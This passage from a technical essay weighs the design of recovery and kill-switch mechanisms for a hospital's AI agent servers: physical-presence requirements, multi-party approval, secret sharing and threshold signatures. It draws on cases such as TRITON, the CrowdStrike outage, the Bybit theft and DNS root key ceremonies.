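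Nvidia denied that its chips had any such feature and argued that they never should. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) attributes the company's statement to David Reber Jr., its chief security officer. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls built-in switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" because they create a single point of failure. It adds that a switch wired into a chip is permanent and beyond the user's control. Nvidia sells chips in both countries, so it had a commercial reason to reassure China and discourage new rules in the United States, but that doesn't make its security argument wrong.

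The point about permanence is strong, because AMI could fix its controller flaw with an update, while a mistake in a circuit lasts as long as the chip. Nvidia's use of history is weaker. It says the Clipper chip had flaws that could let malicious parties tamper with it, but the flaw Blaze found let users avoid the government's access. Clipper is therefore good evidence that a built-in access mechanism can fail to do its job, but poor evidence that outsiders will break in through one.

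*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which appeared before Nvidia's statement, supports chip controls. It argues that chips that reliably report their location could reduce the need for broad export bans. If officials could find and deactivate chips smuggled into a banned country, they might let companies keep selling to the countries along the smuggling route. The paper also accepts that attackers as capable as governments might tamper with the controls, and that careless designs could increase surveillance. Supporters of chip controls and Nvidia therefore agree about many of the dangers, but disagree about whether engineers can make them small enough for the benefits to justify them.

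Nvidia's objection applies much less to a hospital that chooses to install a recovery mechanism on its own servers. In its statement, Nvidia explicitly accepts optional software that the user controls, such as a feature for wiping a lost phone. It objects to a switch that somebody else holds, as with the chip licences described earlier or the vendor kill switch that the Pentagon feared in Anthropic's model. By 2026 Nvidia was offering tools that isolate AI agents and check where a customer's chips are, which is consistent with the statement if customers know about the tools and agree to their use. Someone could still steal the hospital's key, even though the hospital chose to install the mechanism.

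### When recovery is worth the risk

A recovery mechanism is worth having if the harm it prevents outweighs the harm it makes possible. Let *p*<sub>loss</sub> be the yearly chance that the hospital loses control of its system, and *B* the harm that recovery would then avert. Let *p*<sub>abuse</sub> be the yearly chance that someone abuses the recovery mechanism, and *H* the harm they would do. Ignoring the cost of building it, recovery is worthwhile if:

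$$p_{\text{loss}} \times B > p_{\text{abuse}} \times H$$

Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of losing control, that recovery would avert $50 million of harm, and that abuse would cause $400 million. These figures are invented. Recovery then prevents an average of $1 million of harm a year, and the break-even chance of abuse is:

$$p_{\text{abuse}} = \frac{0.02 \times \$50\text{ million}}{\$400\text{ million}} = 0.25\%$$

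The hospital should build the mechanism only if it expects abuse less often than once in 400 years. It should count only abuse that the mechanism makes possible, not damage that an intruder could have done anyway with a stolen administrator password.

Limiting the mechanism's power changes both kinds of harm. The next table keeps the 2% chance of losing control and adds further invented figures for the less powerful designs.

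| Power of the recovery key | Harm averted if control is lost | Harm if someone abuses the key | Break-even chance of abuse per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop only | $10 million | $40 million | 0.5% |
| Restore one fixed, signed version | $40 million | $80 million | 1% |
| Install anything | $50 million | $400 million | 0.25% |

With these figures, the power to restore a fixed version remains worthwhile up to a chance of abuse four times as high as the limit for the power to install anything. The power to install anything is the best of the three options only if the chance of abuse is below 0.0625% a year, or once in 1,600 years. Below that, the extra $10 million of harm averted exceeds the extra damage expected from a thief. A hospital can use the same method with its own estimates, which would change these limits.

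### Why the chances are hard to estimate

A hospital can't learn the chance of abuse from its own experience. After ten years without an incident, the yearly chance could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the chance is below 0.25%, the hospital would need about 1,200 years without an incident. It could combine one year of records from 1,200 hospital groups, but this assumes that incidents at different groups are independent. If the groups all buy the same management controller, one flaw could expose them all at once.

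The records are also incomplete, because people who abuse these mechanisms try to hide it. Eclypsium had been demonstrating attacks on management controllers since 2019, six years before CISA first confirmed that criminals or spies were using such a flaw. Even when a theft is known, investigators may not learn how it happened, and without that nobody can say how likely another one is. Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the hackers got its key, and nine months later it still didn't know how or when they had done it.

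The risk of losing control of a system and the risk of someone abusing its recovery mechanism may also rise together. If a hospital's system is valuable enough to attack, attackers also have reason to steal its recovery key. One compromised laptop might contain both an administrator's password and the instructions for reaching the key.

Suppose that abuse happens only when an intruder who has taken control also captures the recovery key, and that this happens in a fraction *q* of cases. Recovery averts $50 million of harm in the remaining cases, and the captured key adds $400 million of harm in the others. The two sides balance when:

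$$(1 - q) \times \$50\text{ million} = q \times \$400\text{ million}$$

This gives a *q* of one ninth, or about 11%. On these figures, the mechanism does more harm than good if more than one in nine intruders who seize the system also get the recovery key. The yearly chance of losing control doesn't change this threshold, because it affects the benefit and the harm equally. The hospital can't easily measure *q* either, but it can hire a security team to start from a stolen administrator account and try to reach the recovery key. The hospital can then close each route the team finds.

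## Requiring physical access for recovery

Requiring someone to be at the machine or the vault is meant to prevent remote use of a recovery mechanism. An intruder on another continent could know every password at the hospital group and still be unable to reinstall a server. The drawback is that the group's own engineers also have to travel to use the mechanism.

### What presence proves

The simplest way to require physical access is a button on the machine or a jumper, a small removable connector that joins two pins on the circuit board. Regenscheid (2014), in *BIOS Protection Guidelines for Servers*, describes an optional "secure local update" of this kind, which lets an administrator standing at the server install start-up firmware without a signature check. This helps when the firmware is too damaged for a normal update, or when the server blocks a return to an older version. But a button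 can't identify who pressed it, and Regenscheid warns that these servers are vulnerable to rogue administrators and anyone else who can physically reach them.

A technician can also connect a keyboard, laptop or USB drive to a local port on the machine. Input through a local port doesn't prove that someone is at the machine, because many data centres plug in devices that relay the keyboard and screen over a network. Under Regenscheid's guidelines, a remote console doesn't count as physical presence.

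A hardware token is a small device that stores a secret key and signs requests when someone plugs it in. If an engineer leaves the token plugged in, a remote intruder may be able to use it, so many tokens also require a touch. W3C's *Web Authentication*, a standard for logging in to websites with such devices, calls the touch a test of user presence, and its result is only yes or no. Verifying the user requires something more, such as a PIN or a fingerprint, and even a PIN can't distinguish between two colleagues who both know it. The standard defines consent separately, and its definition includes reading and understanding the request. An engineer who touches the token out of habit may be approving an intruder's request.

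The recovery key can also be kept in a vault, as the internet's root keys are. An engineer could then authorise recovery at all 20 hospital sites with one trip to the vault, but so could a burglar who broke in. The vault gives no protection if somebody copied the key before locking it away.

On some machines, software can report that someone is physically present. IBM's *tpm_present Command* describes a tool that sets whether a computer's security chip accepts hardware signals of physical presence, software commands, or both. If software commands are enabled, an intruder who controls the operating system may be able to report falsely that an administrator is at the machine. The hospital should accept only hardware signals and lock that setting, but it should test the setting first because the tool's lock is permanent.

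### The key switch at a petrochemical plant

Industrial controllers, the computers that run machinery, have long had a physical switch that a technician turns with a key. In 2017, attackers got malicious software past such a switch on the safety system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The software was designed to make safety systems stop working or operate unsafely. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the attack to a Russian research institute.

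*Value of PLC Key Switch Monitoring to Keep Critical Systems More Secure*, by the industrial security company Dragos, explains how the attackers did it. An authorised person had left the key in the "Program" position, so they could load their software over the network from an engineer's computer that they had taken over, without going to the plant.

Dragos believes the attack would have failed if the switch had been on "Run". That may be right, but "Run" doesn't protect the whole controller. Dragos' *Ethernet Vulnerabilities in Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS)* reports that attackers can exploit flaws in the network module of the same make of controller even when the switch is on "Run". They could use the flaws to disable the safety system or prepare a later attack.

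MITRE's *Operating Mode Restriction* advises leaving the switch on "Run" or "Remote" in normal use and taking the key out. But what "Remote" allows depends on the manufacturer. On the make of controller in the 2017 attack, it lets other computers change values but not replace the program. On Rockwell's controllers, it also lets an engineer edit the program over the network while the machinery is running.

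The hospital could choose a recovery switch that closes by itself after an hour, so that no technician has to remember to close it. It could also follow Dragos's advice to raise an alarm whenever the switch leaves its normal position.

### Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021

Physical security can also slow down the people it is meant to protect. Facebook (2021) says its outage of 4 October 2021 began when a command issued during routine maintenance disconnected all its data centres from one another and from the internet. The command was meant to check the network's capacity, and a tool that should have blocked it had a bug. According to Communications of the ACM, the outage began at about 11:39 a.m. Eastern time and ended that evening.

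Facebook's engineers couldn't repair the fault remotely because the ordinary network and the separate emergency network were both down. Many of their investigative tools had also failed, so Facebook sent people to the data centres. The buildings are hard to get into, and Facebook designs the equipment inside to be difficult to modify even with physical access. Activating the secure access procedures took extra time, but Facebook doesn't say how much. According to Communications of the ACM, which cites news reports, engineers couldn't get into the data centres at all.

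The visits eventually worked, after every remote method had failed. An organisation that normally recovers its machines over a network therefore still needs a way to recover them in person.

Facebook concluded that better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare accident. The hospital might judge differently, since a delay there affects patients, but it can find out in advance how long the delay would be. Facebook credits its smooth restart to drills in which it takes a whole service, data centre or region offline. The hospital could similarly switch off the network for its electronic door locks at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, send a technician to one site, and time how long that person takes to reach a server.

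### The CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024

In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update forced companies to repair many computers by hand, even though nobody had designed the computers to require it. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the company released the update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Windows computers that had received it crashed. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

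Some computers recovered after a restart because they ran long enough to download the corrected file. Someone had to repair the others in person. CrowdStrike's *Using the Microsoft Recovery Tool for Automated Host Remediation* (2024) describes how a technician plugs in a USB drive, restarts the computer and chooses the drive from a menu. A program on the drive then finds and removes the faulty file.

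If the computer used BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, the technician might first have to type in a recovery key for that particular machine. The encryption is meant to protect data from people with physical access, such as a thief who steals a laptop. But a technician with 50 computers to repair may need 50 different keys. If the company keeps the keys on a server that has also crashed, it has to repair that server first. Microsoft also offered a method that didn't need the key, but it required access to a local administrator account on the machine.

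By 24 July, the number of Windows machines online with CrowdStrike's software was more than 97% of what it had been before the update. It reached about 99% on 29 July, ten days after the crash, and the number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week. These percentages include machines that never crashed or that recovered by themselves, so they understate how slow the manual repairs were. CrowdStrike also introduced automated recovery techniques on 22 July, which makes it harder to tell how much of the progress came from visits to machines.

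On 22 July, CrowdStrike warned that an attacker was using a fake recovery manual to spread software that steals information. Anyone who follows repair instructions from the internet is exposed to this trick, so the hospital should have printed instructions and tested USB drives at each site before it needs them.

### Visiting 20 hospital sites

The hospital group has 50 servers at each of its 20 sites. Suppose each server takes up 15 minutes of a technician's time and two technicians work at each site. Before any travel, one site takes:

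$$\frac{50 \times 15\text{ min}}{2} = 375\text{ min} = 6\text{ h }15\text{ min}$$

With two hours of travel, a site would be ready 8 hours 15 minutes after the technicians set out. To finish all 20 sites on the same day, the group would need 40 technicians, who would work a total of 250 hours, not counting travel. If it had only ten technicians, they could split into five pairs, with each pair visiting one site per day, and the last site would be ready on the fourth day.

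The same rule slows down an attacker. Someone who has stolen the recovery key, but can use it only at a server, has to enter 20 buildings to take over the whole system. Working alone at the technicians' speed, the thief would also need 12 and a half hours at each site. Suppose that security staff have a 10% chance of catching the thief on each visit, and that the visits are independent. The chance of completing all 20 is:

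$$0.9^{20} \approx 12\%$$

The real chance is probably lower, because staff who discover one break-in will warn the other sites. But the thief still has a 90% chance of succeeding at the first site. Requiring physical access limits how far an attack can spread, but the security of each site still depends on how well its server room is protected.

Requiring physical access for recovery can help an attacker who only wants to cause disruption. Someone who remotely corrupts every server may create 250 hours of work for the hospital in a few minutes.

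The hospital could reduce that work by installing one recovery switch per site. A technician would turn a key in a locked cabinet, and all 50 servers would accept a signed recovery order over the management network. This might take less than an hour at each site, and a night-shift employee with the key could do it without travelling. A burglar would also need less time at each site. An intruder on the network could try to send a recovery order while the switch was on, so the servers would still have to check every order's signature.

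### Whoever owns the building

Requiring physical access for recovery gives power to the people who control entry to the site. When the customer hosts the system, the customer may want this. For example, if a hospital's servers can be restored only from inside the hospital, the AI developer can't use the recovery mechanism to interfere with them remotely.

The hospital loses that advantage if it rents space in a commercial data centre. The building's owner could turn the hospital's technicians away during a dispute, or let someone else in. The owner's staff can reach the servers at any time, so requiring physical presence offers no protection against them.

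A customer that rents virtual servers from a cloud company has no machine to visit. In 2024, CrowdStrike told such customers to disconnect the virtual disk from the crashed server, attach it to a new virtual server, delete the faulty file and move the disk back. Customers could do this remotely with their cloud accounts. An intruder who had taken over one of those accounts could change the disk the same way, so the customer has no physical safeguard of its own against tampering.

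A data centre in a hostile state is the worst place for physical gating, because officials there can enter whenever they like, while the developer's staff may be refused visas or risk arrest. A lease is more useful there, though officials with a laboratory may be able to defeat it. The developer may decide not to put its model in that country.

### Satellites, household robots and dishonest technicians

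Nobody can visit most satellites after launch, so requiring someone to press a button on the satellite would make recovery impossible. The operator can require physical access on the ground instead, for example by keeping the recovery key in a vault and signing each recovery order there. The satellite would accept any order with a valid signature, wherever it came from, so this protection depends on the vault being secure and on nobody having copied the key.

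When a robot is in a customer's home, somebody is nearly always there with it, but usually not someone who works for the developer. A customer, a guest or a burglar can press a button on the robot, while the developer's technician needs permission to come in. Everyone in the house should be able to stop the robot in an emergency. A button can also start restoration, provided the robot installs only a version that the developer has signed and that keeps the customer as the robot's owner. A burglar could then use the button to wipe the robot but not to reprogram it.

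The customer can also do some of the technician's work. In 2024, CrowdStrike published a video showing remote employees how to repair their own laptops. A robot's developer could do the same, but would have to protect customers from fake instructions.

A malicious technician can pass every test of physical presence, and probably has a badge and a reason to be in the server room. This is a strong argument against letting presence replace a signature, as it does in Regenscheid's secure local update. If the server requires both, a malicious technician can erase it but can't use the recovery button to install their own software. But an honest technician can then no longer repair a server whose signature-checking firmware is broken, and may have to replace the circuit board. For a hospital with spare servers, that is probably acceptable. Neither rule prevents a technician from opening the case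 and tampering with the electronics.

### Stopping remotely and restoring on site

The hospital could let a remote key stop the servers but require someone on site to restore them. Stopping is urgent because a hijacked agent can place more orders every minute. Once the agents have stopped and staff are ordering by phone, the hospital can wait longer for restoration.

The table compares this design with two simpler ones. It assumes two technicians at every site, two hours of travel, and 15 minutes of work per server. For remote recovery, it assumes that every server restores itself at the same time from a local copy, which takes 20 minutes.

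| Design | When the servers stop | When the last server is restored | What a remote thief with the key can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and restore remotely | Within minutes | Within an hour | Stop or restore all 1,000 servers |
| Stop and restore on site | After about 2 hours | After 8 h 15 min | Nothing without entering a site |
| Stop remotely, restore on site | Within minutes | After 8 h 15 min | Stop all 1,000 servers |

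The combined design limits a remote thief to stopping the servers, but it makes a false stop more disruptive. A thief could halt 1,000 servers in a minute, and the hospital would need a day of visits to restart them all. The thief could then stop them again, so technicians should replace the servers' record of which stop key to trust during the same visit, before they restart anything.

A recovery switch at each site would shorten these outages. For false alarms, the hospital could also give on-site staff a quicker option that restarts the servers without reinstalling them. Staff should use it only after investigators have confirmed that the intruder did nothing except stop the machines.

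If an intruder blocks the remote stop order at one site, a technician there can switch off the power without waiting for the servers' leases to run out. Someone on duty at night needs written authority to do this, because the person who normally gives permission may be unreachable over the same broken network.

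## Requiring several people to approve recovery

If only one person at the hospital group holds the recovery key, nobody can recover the servers while that person is on a flight, and a thief needs to rob, bribe or deceive only that person. Giving copies to five people makes it easier to reach a keyholder at night, but a thief could then get the key from any of the five.

Multi-party authorisation reduces both risks. Under a three-of-five rule (*k* = 3 approvals from *n* = 5 people), the hospital could recover its servers with any two approvers missing, and a thief who had captured two approvers still couldn't use the mechanism. A technical control has to enforce the rule, because a written policy doesn't stop a server from acting on the first valid signature it receives.

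### Approval rules in software

The usual method is a program that holds each request until enough people have approved it. Google uses one to control access to the machines behind its live products. An employee must give a business reason, and another authorised person must agree. *Design for Least Privilege* (Barrett, Joyner and colleagues), another chapter of Google's book on secure systems, lists several benefits. The second person may catch an honest mistake, an attacker has to compromise somebody else too, and the approvals leave a record for investigators.

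If a program checks the approvals, the hospital could add or remove an approver within a minute. An intruder who controlled the program could do the same, or skip the approvals altogether, so it must run on a machine that the ordinary administrator accounts don't control. A stronger version puts the rule in each server's protected firmware, which stores five public keys and rejects any recovery order without three valid signatures. An intruder would then have to defeat the firmware or compromise three approvers.

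### Splitting the key into shares

A second method divides the recovery key. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) opens with a puzzle in which 11 scientists want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Even requiring three of five people would take ten locks and six keys per person.

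Shamir replaced the locks with points on a parabola. The key is the height at which the parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each of the five holders receives a different point on the curve. Three points determine a parabola, so any three holders can reconstruct it and read off the key. Two holders cannot, because infinitely many parabolas pass through any two points.

Brandão, Davidson and colleagues (2019), in *Time to Standardize Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, give a small example in which the key is 6. A person known as the dealer picks two random numbers, here 9 and 8, and writes:

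$$p(x) = 6 + 9x + 8x^2 \pmod{11}$$

The "mod 11" means that the dealer divides each result by 11 and keeps only the remainder. Setting *x* to 0 gives the key. For the first holder, the dealer calculates *p*(1), which is 23, and hands over the remainder, 1. The five shares are 1, 1, 6, 5 and 9.

For any curve of this kind, the first three holders can calculate the key as follows:

$$p(0) = 3p(1) - 3p(2) + p(3) = 3 - 3 + 6 = 6$$

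Other groups of three use different multipliers. If the first two holders try this without the third, they get 3 − 3 + *p*(3), which equals *p*(3) and could be any number from 0 to 10, so they learn nothing about the key. A real key has dozens of digits, so guessing it is hopeless.

The whole key still exists in one place at two moments, when the dealer divides it and when the holders combine their shares. Shamir imagined a signing device that accepts three shares, assembles a temporary key and then destroys it. He noted that the device contains no secret between uses, so nobody needs to protect it against inspection. But malicious software running on the device during a recovery could copy the key, and whoever stole it would never need the holders again. A dishonest holder can also sabotage the recovery by submitting a false share. If the third holder submits 7 instead of 6, the calculation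 gives 7, which is the wrong key. Brandão and colleagues note that more advanced schemes let the holders detect an incorrect share.

### Signing without assembling the key

A threshold signature lets the holders sign an order without reassembling the key, so nobody gets a chance to copy it. Each holder uses their own share to compute part of the signature, and a computer combines the parts. In an example too simple to be secure, signing an order means multiplying the key by a number derived from the order, such as 4. The first three holders multiply their shares by 4 and send 4, 4 and 24, and 24 leaves a remainder of 2. The same formula then gives 3 × 4 − 3 × 4 + 2 = 2. Multiplying the key directly gives the same answer, because 6 × 4 is also 24. The holders don't send their shares, but in this example anyone could divide by 4 to find the key, so real schemes use operations that nobody knows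 how to reverse.

The holders can also create the key jointly, without a dealer. In a NIST announcement, Brandão said, "The computer never has the key in the first place." The finished signature can be identical in form to one made with an ordinary key, so the hospital's servers wouldn't need new firmware to check it.

Standards for these schemes are still at an early stage. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited proposals in January, and NIST scheduled 24 preview talks for late September and October. Brandão and colleagues warn that dividing a key can give attackers more to attack, because the holders' computers have to communicate with one another.

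The table shows what an intruder can do under each method by taking over one computer.

| Method | If it is one approver's computer | If it is the central computer |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rule in software | Send that person's approval for any order | Skip the approvals and issue any order |
| Secret sharing | Copy one share | Copy the whole key during a recovery and use it later |
| Threshold signature | Use one share | Block an order, or ask the holders to sign a false one |

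All three methods fail if the approvers agree to something they haven't understood.

### How many approvers to require

Suppose that each approver has a 5% chance of being compromised in a given year, and a 10% chance of being unreachable when the hospital needs recovery. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that what happens to one approver doesn't affect the others. Under a two-of-three rule, wrongful use requires two or three compromised approvers:

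$$3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 \approx 0.73\%$$

Recovery fails if two or three approvers are unreachable:

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 2.8\%$$

The same method gives the other rows of this table.

| Rule | Chance of wrongful use in a year | Chance of failing to act when needed |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 5% | 10% |
| Two of three | 0.73% | 2.8% |
| Three of five | 0.12% | 0.86% |
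| Four of five | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| Five of five | 0.00003% | 41% |

Moving from two of three approvers to three of five reduces the risks from both lost and stolen shares. With five approvers, raising the number required reduces the risk from theft but increases the risk from loss. Shamir recommended issuing 2*k* − 1 shares when *k* are required, which makes *k* a bare majority. A three-of-five scheme follows this rule and survives the loss of any two shares and the theft of any two.

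A rule that everyone must agree may be the first to fail, because one lost key is enough to block recovery. In November 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members design systems like these, had to void its election. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) reports that counting the votes required all three trustees' keys and one trustee, Moti Yung, had lost his. Yung is a cryptographer who had helped to develop ways of renewing key shares, so expertise did not prevent the loss. The association required only two of the three keys for the repeat election. With the percentages above, that change cuts the chance of failure from 27% to 2.8%, but it also allows two trustees to collude, which the original rule was meant to prevent.

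### Checks that fail together

The small numbers in the table depend on the approvers failing independently. Five independent checks that each miss an error one time in ten would all miss it one time in 100,000, but people who know that others will check tend to check less carefully themselves. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter by the security engineer Ross Anderson, describes how several checks failed together at the US Air Force in 2007. A plane flew from North Dakota to Louisiana with six live nuclear warheads that should have been dummies. The schedule was out of date, the ground crew didn't look through the portholes that would have shown the warheads, the control centre didn't check the identification numbers, and the navigator didn't look at the wing carrying the live missiles. The warheads were missing for 36 hours.

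An attacker can also create a shared failure on purpose. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that one deception fools every approver. The chance of wrongful use under a three-of-five rule becomes:

$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.00116 \approx 1.1\%$$

That is about ten times the earlier figure, and requiring all five approvers would only reduce it to 1.0%. The invented figures used earlier to weigh recovery's harm against its benefit gave a limit of 0.25% a year for a key that can install anything. Requiring three of five approvers keeps the risk well below that limit until the chance of a shared deception is included, which raises it to more than four times the limit. The hospital would gain far more by halving the chance of a shared deception than by adding a sixth approver.

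### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.46 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. The money was in a wallet controlled by a program on Ethereum, a public digital ledger, and the program released funds only with enough valid signatures. Bybit required at least three signers, according to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025). *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (Curvegrid, 2025) reports that the transaction that gave the thieves control carried valid signatures from three of the six signers.

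The signers viewed and approved transactions through a web page run by another company, Safe. According to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*, the security firm Sygnia found that the attackers had apparently taken over a Safe developer's computer and used it to insert malicious code aimed specifically at Bybit's signers. Bybit and Safe each published an account giving this same cause, according to CryptoSlate's *Bybit exploit tied to Safe developer machine vulnerability*.

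Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) explains that the code made the page show the signers a routine transaction while sending them a different one to sign. That transaction replaced the program controlling the wallet with one the attackers controlled. The signers had little chance of noticing because they were "blind signing", or approving data without being able to read what it would do. The thieves moved everything out within 13 blocks, which takes less than three minutes on Ethereum.

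Every Bybit signer used the same page, so requiring all six signatures would probably have made no difference. Threshold signatures wouldn't have helped either, since the attackers never needed to steal a key.

The hospital could lose its servers the same way. Three approvers might see a request to restore release 42 at one site, while their hardware tokens sign an order to replace the list of trusted recovery keys at all 20. To prevent this, each approver should read the order on a second device that gets its information by a separate route. Barrett and colleagues say approval systems are often weak because everyone uses the same kind of office computer, and an attacker who can compromise one can often compromise several. They found that giving each person a second workstation was expensive and hard to maintain, so they suggest having users confirm risky requests on a specially secured phone.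 The phone has to display the actual order, in words the approver understands. This protects against compromised workstations but not against a dishonest employee, so they recommend also requiring a second person's approval.

Approvers can check a narrow order, such as "restore release 42 at site 7", much more easily than a file of commands that could do anything. Bybit's wallet accepted a replacement for its own controlling program through the same approval process as a routine transaction. A delay of even an hour before the change took effect might have given someone time to notice it. The hospital's servers should treat a change of recovery keys as a separate kind of order that requires more approvers and a waiting period of a day or more.

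### The internet's root key

The domain name system turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Digital signatures protect the answers from tampering, and the chain of signatures starts with a single root key. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) uses this key in formal ceremonies, normally every three months, at secure sites in California and Virginia. The key is stored in tamper-resistant devices called hardware security modules, which are kept inside safes, according to IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020).

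Staff can't normally hold a ceremony on their own, because volunteers from outside the organisation, called trusted community representatives, have the keys to deposit boxes containing cards that the ceremony requires. *DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe* (Schneier, 2020) describes a process lasting a few hours in which everyone checks each step and the public can watch a live stream. Other volunteers hold shares of the key that protects the backup copies, and would be needed only if the modules at both sites were lost. They live in different countries, which makes it hard for any one government or disaster to reach enough of them.

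The ceremony due at 21:00 UTC on 12 February 2020 didn't take place because a lock on one of the safes had jammed. Staff in California discovered the fault the day before, after some participants had already flown in. Davies told participants that the ceremony might have to move to the duplicate site in Virginia (*Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, 2020). Repair work began on Friday 14 February, but the ceremony also missed its new start time of 18:00 UTC on Saturday. Workers opened the safe later that day, and Davies scheduled the ceremony for midnight UTC, three days and three hours late.

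All the approvers were willing and available, so a calculation based only on unreachable people would not have accounted for this failure. The delay was tolerable because each ceremony prepares signatures for months ahead, but the hospital may need its recovery key within the hour. The hospital should keep shares in separate places, so that one jammed lock blocks only one share, and test every lock regularly.

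The pandemic strained the system further two months later. For the ceremony on 23 April 2020, four community representatives sent their deposit-box keys to the organisation's staff, who acted on their behalf, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). The Register (2020) reports that the organisers had considered drilling the boxes open. They also produced nine months of signatures at once, because nobody knew when the next normal ceremony could be held.

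These decisions were sensible and made in public, but for one ceremony the staff held the physical keys that were supposed to require outsiders' cooperation. An organisation under enough pressure will make exceptions to its own rule, and an intruder could invent an emergency to get one. The hospital should therefore decide beforehand who may stand in for a missing approver.

### Nuclear weapons: always and never

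Governments want nuclear weapons to work whenever the proper authority orders their use, and never otherwise. Measures that serve one aim tend to weaken the other. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, describes the two-person rule as a common way to manage this tension. At various points in the chain of command, the rule requires at least two people to agree before an action can go ahead.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, US ships dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59. Its captain thought war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. He could fire it only if all three senior officers on board agreed, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused.

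A rule like this can't help when everyone at the weapon agrees to use it, or when somebody captures the weapon. In the early 1960s, the US kept hundreds of nuclear weapons in allied countries under very light US guard. Anderson quotes a report to President Kennedy about a loaded aircraft on a German runway, with a foreign pilot in the cockpit and one 18-year-old American sentry beside it. Kennedy ordered technical controls on the 7,000 weapons assigned to NATO commands.

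The resulting locks, called permissive action links, keep a weapon from arming until someone enters a code. The code comes from a higher authority, so even a crew that unanimously wanted to use the weapon couldn't arm it alone. The hospital gets similar protection by requiring both a technician at the server and signatures from approvers elsewhere, because two dishonest technicians on the same night shift would lack the signatures.

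Because the code was controlled centrally, US planners worried from the late 1970s that a Soviet strike on the country's leaders would leave its weapons intact but unusable. Secret sharing offered a backup by letting certain combinations of officials or commanders jointly release the code. In Anderson's example, any two cabinet ministers, any three generals, or one minister and two generals could arm a weapon. Officers on Britain's missile submarines instead have everything they need to launch in safes on board, along with a letter from the prime minister, so the missiles remain usable even if the government no longer exists.

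People who care mainly that a system always works when needed may also undermine its lock. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that US Strategic Air Command kept the authorisation codes for its Minuteman missiles at 00000000 until 1977. Others say this was only one of the codes involved. The hospital can guard against staff weakening its lock by holding surprise drills in which a recovery order with too few signatures must fail.

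The comparison has limits. No hospital could afford the armed guards and unannounced inspections that protect nuclear weapons. The hospital can also repair most of the damage from a wrongful recovery, so it needs much less strict safeguards against one.

### Pressure and threats

An approval has little value if the approver can't refuse. Barrett and colleagues warn that an engineer may feel unable to reject a suspicious request from a manager, or from someone standing at their desk. They suggest letting approvers refer a decision to a security team afterwards, or having independent staff audit a sample of approvals. Neither measure helps much if one executive can dismiss all five approvers.

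Stopping an attacker who uses violence or blackmail requires other countermeasures. Under a three-of-five rule, threatening one approver isn't enough, and the approvers are harder to reach if they live in different cities and the hospital doesn't publish their names. A signing device could also accept a duress code, which appears to approve the order but warns the other approvers. The attacker may know about such codes, so the hospital shouldn't expect an approver to risk their life by using one. A safer device would be unable to produce a valid approval until several hours after the request, even if its owner wanted it to.

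An attacker may prefer to prevent recovery. If all five approvers must agree, the attacker can do this by threatening one of them or stealing one token, but if any three of the five are enough, the attacker has to stop three people.

### Replacing approvers

Approvers change jobs, retire and die, and a departing employee may keep a copy of their share. With Shamir's scheme, the hospital can issue new shares without changing the key by drawing a new random curve through the same starting point. In the small example, the new curve could be:

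$$p(x) = 6 + 3x + x^2 \pmod{11}$$

The five new shares are 10, 5, 2, 1 and 2. If a thief combines the first holder's old share with the second and third holders' new ones, the formula gives 3 × 1 − 3 × 5 + 2 = −10, which has a remainder of 1 instead of the key, 6. If the hospital renews the shares every year, a thief who steals one a year will never have three that work together. But three shares from the same year still reveal the key, however old they are. If the hospital suspects that three such shares have leaked, it has to replace the key on every server.

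Rules for deputies also need care, because they can leave one person holding several approvals. Anderson warns that when a commander dies, the deputy shouldn't end up with both halves of a key. The hospital could make the same mistake by naming its head of IT as the substitute for three approvers, who might all be away at the same time.

Shamir also showed how to give senior people more shares. In his company example, the president holds three, each vice-president two and every other executive one, so the president can sign a cheque alone. Using the same arrangement for recovery would let a thief take over 1,000 servers by capturing one person.

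### Getting approval quickly

Recovery can start as soon as the required number of approvers, *k*, have answered. Suppose a hospital calls its five approvers at 3 a.m. Four answer after 5, 10, 20 and 90 minutes, and the fifth answers in the morning. If three must approve, recovery can start after 20 minutes, but if all five must, it has to wait until morning. The hospital can shorten the wait by choosing approvers in different time zones or paying them to be on call.

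Less dangerous actions can require fewer approvers. Any one of the five might be allowed to suspend the agents' drug orders, any two to stop the servers, and any three to restore a known-good state. With the percentages used earlier, there is about a 23% chance each year that at least one of the five is compromised. A single approver should therefore have only powers whose misuse the hospital can survive. Suspending drug orders meets that standard because the pharmacy can reverse a wrongful suspension in minutes.

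Approvers could also do some of their work in advance, as happens at the root key ceremonies. They could meet every three months to sign an order that restores one fixed version of the system and expires at the next meeting. Each site could keep a copy of the order in a safe, so a technician would need only to open the safe to restore the system. A burglar who stole the order could use it to install only that version.

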